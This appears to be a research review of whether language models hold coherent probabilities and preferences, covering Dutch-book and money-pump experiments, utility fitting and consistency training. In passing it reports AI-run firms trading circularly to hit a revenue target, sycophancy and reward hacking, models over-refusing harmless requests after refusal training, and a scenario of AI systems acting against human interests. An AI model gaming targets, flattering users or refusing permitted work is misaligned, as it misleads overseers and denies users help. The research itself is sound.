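In Goldstein's example, A and B exclude each other, and the model is uncertain between three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Weight the model gives the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
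|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent by itself. A model that gives its most likely answer will give 30% for A and 40% for B when asked about them separately, as in the top row. When asked about "A or B", it will give 30%, because the other two rows both contain that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. The answer consistent with its first two would be 70%.

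A casino offers bets that pay $100, and the model treats its own percentages as fair prices. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, so it starts $40 down. It loses that $40 in every case, because if either A or B happens, it wins $100 on one bet and owes $100 on the bet it sold, and if neither happens, no bet pays out.

A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the loss by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The first two figures sum to the third, so the casino has no guaranteed profit. A model could do the same calculation while reasoning, so the example does not show that every language model must lose.

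Offering the bets in separate chats may also make the test unfair. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter as a bookie who knows no more than the agent, and Goldstein says that his example meets this condition. The bookie has no extra knowledge about A and B, but he knows about all three bets, while the model sees only one in each chat. A loss under those conditions is better evidence that relying on the model is risky than that any one answer was unreasonable.

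Dutch books test whether beliefs are coherent, not whether values are, so a model could give coherent odds that a friend's project will fail and still have a preference cycle over what to tell him.

### How much a bookie could earn

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured these losses for 15 models. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as a rise of any size. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date, asking each question in a separate session.

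A program then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i and bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), the measure is

max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A stake of 1 means a bet that pays $1. The measure is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

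In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who used these probabilities as prices, bought a bet on each outcome and sold the combined bet would earn about 0.033 whatever happened, or 0.011 per unit staked across the three bets.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Goldstein's invented example, a loss of $40 on three $100 bets, comes to 0.133 on the same scale. Nobody traded at these odds, so the profits only measure incoherence. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

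Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, who mentioned, for example, having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes raised the guaranteed profit significantly, some about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one offering a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling may have raised the answers for both an event and its opposite, which cannot both be 70% likely.

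Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. This fits poorly with Goldstein's explanation that incoherent answers come from uncertainty between hypotheses. The model's answers still did not fit together, so it seems not to meet the requirement that probabilities respect meaning. Goldstein's conclusion about separate chats holds for this model, but apparently for a different reason.

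#### Separate chats against one dialogue

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell to roughly what rounding would produce. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, came closer to an ordinary conversation by asking related questions one after another. They gave three models 30 sets of questions about future events. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When they asked them in one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set allowed a Dutch book for Gemma 4 31B.

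In separate chats, for example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, which is harder to achieve. If Gemini sold a bet paying $100 on the first outcome for $60 and bought one on the second for $80, it would lose at least $20.

The rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted a gap of one percentage point the same as a gap of 20, and they sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so noise alone would produce some violations. Some of their paired questions also differ slightly in meaning, since a court can block a rule without striking it down. Even so, the rate falls sharply within one dialogue, which supports Goldstein's distinction between the two agents.

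A shared conversation may improve consistency less for value judgments than for probability estimates. A model that has given a Democratic presidential candidate a 50% chance of winning can subtract to get the chance of any other outcome. If it has only ranked honesty above kindness, it can't calculate from that where respect for independence belongs.

### Tests that offer a model trades

Fewer studies test money pumps directly. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that incoherent probabilities in language models can be directly exploited by constructing Dutch books, and intransitive rankings by constructing money pumps. A pump built from a model's stated rankings identifies the trades that should attract the model, but doesn't establish whether it would accept them one after another, paying a fee each time.

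In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), researchers asked a model which of two resources it would rather have in a game, repeated this for every pair and looked for cycles. They then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. This study did not involve trades either, so it tested whether a model rejects a cycle that someone has pointed out, not whether it would pay to trade around one.

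In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, models make and accept offers, and some of their trades are circular. Two firms run by GPT-6 Astra each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. The researchers had set a revenue target, and the exchange let each firm record $30,000 of sales. It was not a money pump, because neither firm paid more than it received.

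None of these experiments took a model with a known preference cycle through a series of paid trades. Such a test would take few resources. A researcher could measure the three choice probabilities in fresh contexts, then give the model an account containing A and some money. The researcher would offer to swap the model's A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a small fee each time. Half the runs would use a fresh context for each offer, and the other half would put all three offers in one conversation.

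If the model accepted each trade 90% of the time, it would accept all three in 73% of the fresh-context runs. A model with an equally firm transitive ranking would do so in 8%, because it would accept one of the trades 10% of the time. If the 90% were 60% instead, the figures would be 22% and 14%, and telling the two models apart would take many more runs. The fee also matters, because a model might pick A over B every time and still refuse to pay for the exchange.

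### Who would bear the loss

A language model has no money of its own to lose. Buchanan and Foster point out that a counterparty who exploits a model's preference cycle takes money from the principal, the person who delegated the decision. That person may have transitive preferences and never see the cycle, but still bears the loss unless a contract or the law shifts it to the company that supplied the model.

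Protecting the user may be easier than making the model coherent. A program could give the model a record of earlier trades in every new chat, limit the total fees, or require approval before the model buys back something it has just sold. Advice on personal matters rarely leaves such a record. Someone who asks about a friend's project in two separate chats may get conflicting answers and, by acting on both, praise the project one day and have to explain the next day why it is failing.

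Goldstein also sees a benefit in exploitability. If AI systems acquired resources and began to act against human interests, people could use money pumps to take those resources away. He acknowledges that a system that can read its earlier choices might escape the pump, so he suggests that keeping conversations short could be safer. But anyone who traded with a well-behaved model could exploit the same weakness, and the model's users would lose the money.

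## Whether coherence grows as models become more capable

Preference cycles may be a temporary weakness. Some AI researchers predict that as systems become more capable, they will stop making choices that give something up for no gain, and will act as if they maximised expected utility. Critics dispute the argument behind this prediction, and experiments on language models have given conflicting results.

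### Why capable agents might become coherent

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007, claiming that a system will waste resources unless it acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a similar case in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A typical example of such waste is an agent that pays a cent to turn a switch on and another cent to turn it off again.

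The argument has three steps:

1. Mathematical theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about, and better off in none, than another strategy it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies.
3. Such systems will therefore act as expected-utility maximisers.

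Thornley denies the first step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to the four axioms for preferences between gambles, but it is not about losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Although an agent with gaps in its preferences is not an expected-utility maximiser, Thornley's policy about options already turned down would protect it from losses.

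A critic replied with a short theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between options. If the agent never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it began, and it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles.

Even if the wider prediction about expected utility fails, agents under pressure to avoid guaranteed losses would still have a reason to give up their preference cycles. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can put a price on every switch between options and that these prices don't depend on what happened earlier. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model that can read its previous answers.

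#### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that acting as if one maximised a utility function means very little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, its utility function could rate that exact history above every other. The professor who pays $60 to trade through three contracts and end up where she started would be maximising a utility function that gives 1 to that series of trades and 0 to everything else. Shah concludes that coherence in this sense doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals.

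*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing for a pressure towards pursuing goals rather than a logical guarantee. Such a pressure would make the prediction worrying only if it favoured utility functions about things like money or power, because a utility function that rates one exact series of trades highest gives the agent no wider aim.

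Shah's objection is much weaker when researchers fix the options in advance. If the options are three contracts, rather than whole histories of trading, no utility function fits a preference cycle among them. A model can therefore fail a test on a fixed list of outcomes, so passing the test is informative.

#### Whether anything would push AI systems to avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructed the argument from exploitation in detail and also concluded that it fails, though he thinks how it fails is useful for modelling advanced AI. One difficulty is that Gustafsson's money pump assumes only a possible exploiter, but forecasting that models will become more coherent requires something that actually penalises cycles.

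Chatbots face little pressure to be coherent, because their training rarely penalises a model for ranking honesty above kindness in one chat and below it in another. An AI system that traded on its own account for months would have more to lose from such inconsistency. The theoretical argument is therefore a better guide to trading systems than to models that give personal advice, for which the experiments matter more.

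### What "more capable" can mean

Experiments on this question vary three things that are easy to confuse. Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. General capability is how well a model does on tests of knowledge and problem-solving. Reasoning time is how much text the model writes to itself before it answers.

Larger models usually score higher on tests, but a recent small model can beat an older large one. Many models can also answer the same question with or without reasoning. A finding that larger models have fewer preference cycles would not show that longer reasoning reduces them, or vice versa.

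### A utility function for 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that coherence grows comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones in early 2025. They defined coherence as completeness and transitivity. The models made forced choices between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked only about those likely to be most informative.

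They fitted a version of the Thurstone model to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which describes how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of picking x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.3 instead, it picks x 99% of the time.

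In this formula, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher average utility. A fitted utility model therefore cannot contain a majority cycle, and any cycle in the real answers produces wrong predictions. Mazeika and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting and found that the fitted utilities predicted the choices on those pairs more accurately for larger language models.

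They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models improved and was below 1% in the largest. Random answers would form a cycle in 25% of sets, so the result is strong evidence that the largest models were not choosing at random.

#### Why the fall in cycles is hard to interpret

Some of the fall may reflect firmer choices rather than better-ordered ones. Suppose a model has a perfectly transitive ranking of three options and picks the higher-ranked one with probability p in every pair. A single round of three answers will be circular with probability

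p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p).

Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options and, for each pair, independently picks the higher-ranked one with probability p. Its three choices form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 24% if p is 0.6, 9% if p is 0.9 and just under 1% if p is 0.99. Mazeika and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of cycles in sampled preferences. If the samples reproduce the variation in a model's answers, a model that only became more decisive would show the same kind of drop. They did find that more capable models were more decisive, which they treat as a sign of completeness.

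Many comparisons between the listed outcomes are also easy. A model that prefers a large fall in global poverty to a kayak is unlikely to form a cycle that includes both. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triads, so a cycle rate of 1% would still mean about 207,000 cycles, probably concentrated among close comparisons such as honesty against kindness. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged choices over different framings and both orders of the options, which can remove or create cycles.

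"Utility Engineering" describes the decline in preference cycles as an effect of scale, but it plots cycles against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so its figure is evidence about general capability, not size alone. Skill at multiple-choice questions could also explain part of the trend. A model that struggles to match a letter to the option beside it will do badly on MMLU and will also give erratic forced choices, whatever its values are.

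Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. In larger models, the probes explained choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This makes it less likely that the ranking is just a product of the fitting procedure. But a probe could be detecting how good an outcome would sound to most people, and a model that had learned this would give coherent answers even if it had no values of its own.

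#### A repeat with newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitting utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies or numbers of lives saved in groups defined by religion, country or animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. The models also passed transitivity checks.

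Size made little difference to coherence in this group, at least by this measure. Qwen3.5 9B, a small recent model, reached 93.6%, and the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 reached 93.4%. Scores this high left little room for a difference to appear, and outcomes that state how many lives someone saves are easy to rank.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues argue that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes is a weak test, because preferences that reflect real values should extend to new cases, such as better and worse versions of the same outcome. From the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used, they kept outcomes with a single feature that could vary by degrees, such as the depth of a recession. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each. After people and another model, GPT-5.5, checked them, there were 100 "ladders" of seven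 versions each.

Each model compared every version with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, with ten trials in each order. That makes 420,000 choices per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, the result is a curve of seven win rates, from the worst version to the best. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

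Each model produced 3,000 curves. An average of 59.5% passed across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning. "Clear trend" is the share of curves in which a statistical test found that choices followed the order of the versions.

| Model | Strict test, no reasoning | Strict test, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
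|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that reasoning matters more than size.

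#### Small dips and flat curves

The strict test fails a curve even for a small dip. In the researchers' example, a curve fails because the win rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48 between the fourth and fifth versions. That dip is not a preference cycle. In a cycle, the model would pick the fourth version over the comparison statement more than half the time, the statement over the fifth version more than half the time, and the fifth version over the fourth. The strict score counts a dip as a failure whether or not it is part of a cycle.

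Chance alone can produce dips when a model's choices vary. Suppose the true win rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 between two versions. With 20 independent trials of each, the observed rate would still fall about one time in five.

Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which reduces random noise but probably made repeated trials nearly identical, at least when the model answered immediately. If a model's probability of choosing the ladder statement falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its most likely answer changes and the win rate can drop from 1 to 0. Win rates near 0 and 1 are therefore weak evidence for Ajayi and colleagues' view that models commit decisively.

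Their other measures suggest that most curves are roughly in order. The nearest curve that keeps moving in one direction explained 93% of the variation in the win rates on average. A version's place on the ladder also significantly helped to predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training, passed the strict test on only 10.1% of curves, yet its curves were among the closest to a steady progression. The researchers scored this model from its token probabilities, which are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure.

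The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always ranks a fall in global poverty above its own finances will reject all seven versions of a financial outcome. These choices are coherent, but they don't show whether the model responds to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score, and its average curve was notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% showed a clear trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

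Using a language model to judge the ladders is a smaller worry, because other models largely agreed with GPT-5.5's ordering. When they compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the one GPT-5.5 had ranked higher 97.3% of the time on average. That average includes easy comparisons between the worst version and the best, though, and neighbouring versions may have been harder to tell apart.

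#### Size and reasoning

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the strict score rose from Nano to Mini and then fell for the standard model, both with and without reasoning. Ministral 3B, a very small model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, almost the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a steady gain from size. However, three models from one family are too few to rule out a trend across many models, and the standard GPT-5.4 did better than Mini on another measure, agreeing more often with the order of the versions within a ladder.

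Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, may itself make values more coherent, but they did not test this.

Reasoning raised the strict score by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 models, the only family tested that showed a large benefit. In the other three models, the score rose by 4.1 points for Opus and 2.1 for Nemotron, and fell by 8.8 for GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

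In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. One explanation is that models become more one-sided when they reason, so more of their curves stay near 0 or 1. This would raise the strict score without making the models better at responding to improvements. One-sidedness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the GPT-5.4 models' curves also came closer to a steady progression with reasoning.

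The gain from reasoning was larger for some subjects than others. Without reasoning, models passed the strict test on 68% of curves about life and species and 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 39%, although the two averages cover somewhat different sets of models. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about freedom. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about freedom and one about religion, too few to show how models handle a whole subject.

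### Whether errors become more consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of coherence. They asked whether a model that fails a task many times fails in the same way each time. They divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that comes from answers changing between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error due to variance, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

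A model can become more reliable and still score worse on error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. The larger model makes fewer errors and varies less, but its error-incoherence is 0.60, compared with 0.25 for the small one.

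Hägele and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3 at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though they describe the rise as noisy. They also trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

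#### Two kinds of longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question by the same model and found that attempts with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The first comparison does not show that thinking longer makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can often make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. Raising the reasoning budget is closer to what Ajayi and colleagues did when they switched reasoning on, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

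#### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the name of the measure. A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were almost all variance, while a broken model would count as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. He also argues that increasing model size left coherence unchanged or improved it in most of the experiments.

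In the discussion that followed, a commenter, apparently one of the paper's authors, agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, revised the accompanying blog post to clarify that the measure is separate from how often a model is wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

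For value judgments, the measure has two further limits. Measuring bias requires a correct answer, which questions about values usually lack. A model could also give the same circular answers in every run, which would be a preference cycle with no variance. The study is therefore more relevant to reversals than to cycles. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the answers differed. The answers varied more when the reasoning was longer on average. A user who raises a hard problem in two separate chats may therefore get different answers, even from a model that reasons at length.

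### Whether coherent choices guide action

The theoretical prediction concerns what capable agents do, but most of these experiments record models' stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, though the answers were still statements about imaginary situations. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and the rate rose with capability.

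Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes work as incentives. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which of the two texts was better without seeing the promises.

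The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
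| An instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better under the effort instruction, and the judges could detect the improvement. The results for harmful causes show that a promised outcome can sometimes affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model, and that misaligned preferences inferred from such choices are not necessarily a safety concern.

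The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Developers train assistants to do good work whoever benefits, so a preference might have no effect on effort but still affect which charity an assistant recommends. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

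Results therefore depend on what researchers count as behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to pick one of two tasks and do it, but used only the choice to measure revealed preference. Choosing a task is more like recommending a donation than like writing an essay whose quality is measured.

The strength of a model's stated preference can depend on the answer format. In an experiment posted online, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, either in free text or in a fixed format. Each model favoured and disfavoured the same tasks in both formats, but some ratings differed substantially in size. In free text, the models sometimes refused to choose between two harmful tasks, but the fixed format did not allow them to refuse.

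A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices when it has to deal with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated priorities with their choices in three games that set a player's own gain against the common good. When not told to play a character, the models expressed more concern for others and the environment than their choices reflected. Some of the difference may come from poor strategy, since a player can care about others and still misjudge which move helps them.

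A model that consistently ranks the full truth above encouragement in forced choices may still write a soothing message when a user asks for help with a conversation. A researcher could test this by asking the model to draft the message and having people who don't know its ranking judge whether the draft favors the full truth or encouragement. Repeating the test across models of different sizes, with reasoning on and off, would show whether models' actions match their stated preferences more closely as those preferences become more coherent.

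## Whether models should be trained to have coherent preferences

Developers can train a model to give more consistent answers, and several research groups have tried. Whether they should depends on what they want to keep consistent. At least four targets are called coherence, and a model can meet one and miss the others. The table applies them to the example of the friend with the failing project, where the options are telling the full truth (A), giving encouragement (B) and offering no opinion (C).

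| Target | Example of a failure | What a model that meets the target could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant wording and order | It picks whichever of A and B the user names first | Prefer A to B, B to C and C to A under every wording |
| No preference cycle within one conversation | It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same turn | Rank A first in one conversation and C first in the next |
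| The same ranking across conversations | Two users ask the same question and get opposite advice | Have no ranking of B and C in any conversation |
| A ranking of every pair | It has no ranking of B and C | Rank B first even when the friend is about to lose his savings |

Models should ignore the order in which options are listed, because nobody wants advice that depends on which option they typed first. This does not justify removing preference cycles, since each preference in a cycle may rest on a reason that holds however the question is worded. The money-pump argument does count against cycles, but it has little bearing on two strangers who get different advice in separate chats. Fairness is a better objection to that inconsistency, because if their problems are the same, one of them has probably had worse advice.

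None of these arguments requires a model to rank every pair. A model that finds B and C too different to compare can still treat all users alike. It can also avoid trades that leave it worse off by never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

### From a made-up question to a penalty

Andrews proposes training penalties that need only the model's own answers, whereas most training methods need someone to judge which answers are good. He relies on representation theorems, which prove that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some utility function, set of probabilities, or both could account for them. One penalty is the size of the best Dutch book against the model's probabilities. Another is how far the model's efficiency index on budget choices falls below 1. A third depends on whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain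 how the model spreads money over uncertain payouts.

A training step with the budget penalty might go as follows. A program asks the model to play a charity's cook and spend 12 on rice and beans. When rice costs 1 per kilogram and beans cost 2, the model buys 2 kg of rice and 5 kg of beans. When the program swaps the prices, the model buys 5 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans. On each occasion the other basket would have cost only 9, so the two choices contradict each other. The index e is 9/12, or 0.75, and the penalty is 0.25. The program then adjusts the model to reduce

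usual training loss + λ(1 − e),

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

If the model moves to 3 kg of rice and 4.5 kg of beans at the first prices, and the reverse at the second, the penalty halves to 0.125. It reaches zero if the model buys 4 kg of each both times, but also if the model spends everything on whichever food is cheaper, even though that would make poor meals. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible preferences, so he wants the penalties to supplement other training signals.

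He also recommends describing each problem in several ways, so that the model is penalized for choices that change with the wording as well as for cycles. He would compare answers only within one assigned role, because it is unclear whether a model should give the same answers in different roles.

#### Penalising circular answers about values

Honesty and kindness have no prices, so a developer would need a different penalty. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general form. They define a function φ that scores a set of questions x and answers y together, and train the model to raise its average value,

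E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)].

For the friend's project, φ could be −1 when the answers to the three two-way questions form a cycle and 0 otherwise. This would discourage cycles, but the model could remove a cycle by reversing any one of the three answers. Depending on which one it reversed, it would rank truth, encouragement or silence first, and φ would score all three rankings equally.

The penalty would also push the model to be more decisive. Even with a transitive ranking, a hesitant model gives circular answers more often than a firm one, so training would reward near-certainty even on questions where hesitation is appropriate. A developer could avoid this by estimating the choice probabilities from repeated answers and penalising only majority cycles, but this would take many more answers per question.

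### A trial of the Dutch-book penalty

Andrews did not train a model. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, did so with a penalty on inconsistent probabilities. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on yes-or-no questions of fact. In half the runs he added the profit that a bettor could guarantee from a statement and its negation,

|p(statement) + p(negation) − 1| / 2,

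and from differences between the model's answers to a Russian and an English version of the question. A model that gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.5 would lose 0.15 per unit staked.

The penalty cut the median profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003, measured on statements the model had not seen in training. But two of the four penalised runs became consistent but lost accuracy, falling to chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that this happened when a model gave everything a probability of 0.5, or when it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth.

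He then weakened the penalty and added a term that punished inaccurate probabilities for statements whose truth he knew. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without either addition, and factual accuracy was slightly higher (84.8% compared with 83.2%). Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The improvement extended to a logical pattern he had left out of training. Results were worse with a 7-billion-parameter version, where one of four runs fell to 51% on factual questions.

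This remedy is hard to apply to value judgments. Known facts kept the model from settling on consistent but empty answers, and there is no comparable list of correct answers for weighing honesty against kindness. A model could pass a consistency test by telling everyone "it depends." Pres and colleagues anticipate such overly cautious answers and suggest also training for helpfulness. That would probably prevent the emptiest answers, but human judgments of what is helpful would then determine much of what the model ends up preferring.

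### Consistency training

Another approach trains a model to answer altered versions of a question as it answered the plain version. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added a line in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answers. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong answer on new questions, and their accuracy when the user expressed no opinion.

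| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

A variant that matched the model's internal activity on the two prompts, instead of its replies, worked about equally well against sycophancy. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work that applied the method to another problem, persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from its assigned character.

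The same training can make a model ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse harmful requests hidden inside role-play and other disguises. On one test, the share of such requests that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, and the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test. This drop was smaller with milder settings, and the researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests would also reduce it.

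For moral advice, the hard part is deciding which changes to a prompt are irrelevant. The order of two options clearly is irrelevant, but a remark such as "he can't take it right now" can be evidence as well as pressure. A developer who treated every such remark as a distraction would train the model to disregard evidence.

#### Reinforcing what a model already does

Consistency training also assumes that the answer to the plain question is a good one. To test what happens when it is not, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open models bad habits and then applied seven consistency training methods. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, became less common in 63% of runs, but sycophancy did so in only 25%. The two methods that Irpan and colleagues had used raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points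 on average.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually answered plain questions well, and training spread those good answers to the altered prompts. In the newer study, the models' own answers were often already sycophantic. Africa and Mani also suggest that sycophancy is a more consistent behavior than reward hacking. When they compared the training answers that two sizes of Llama produced, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

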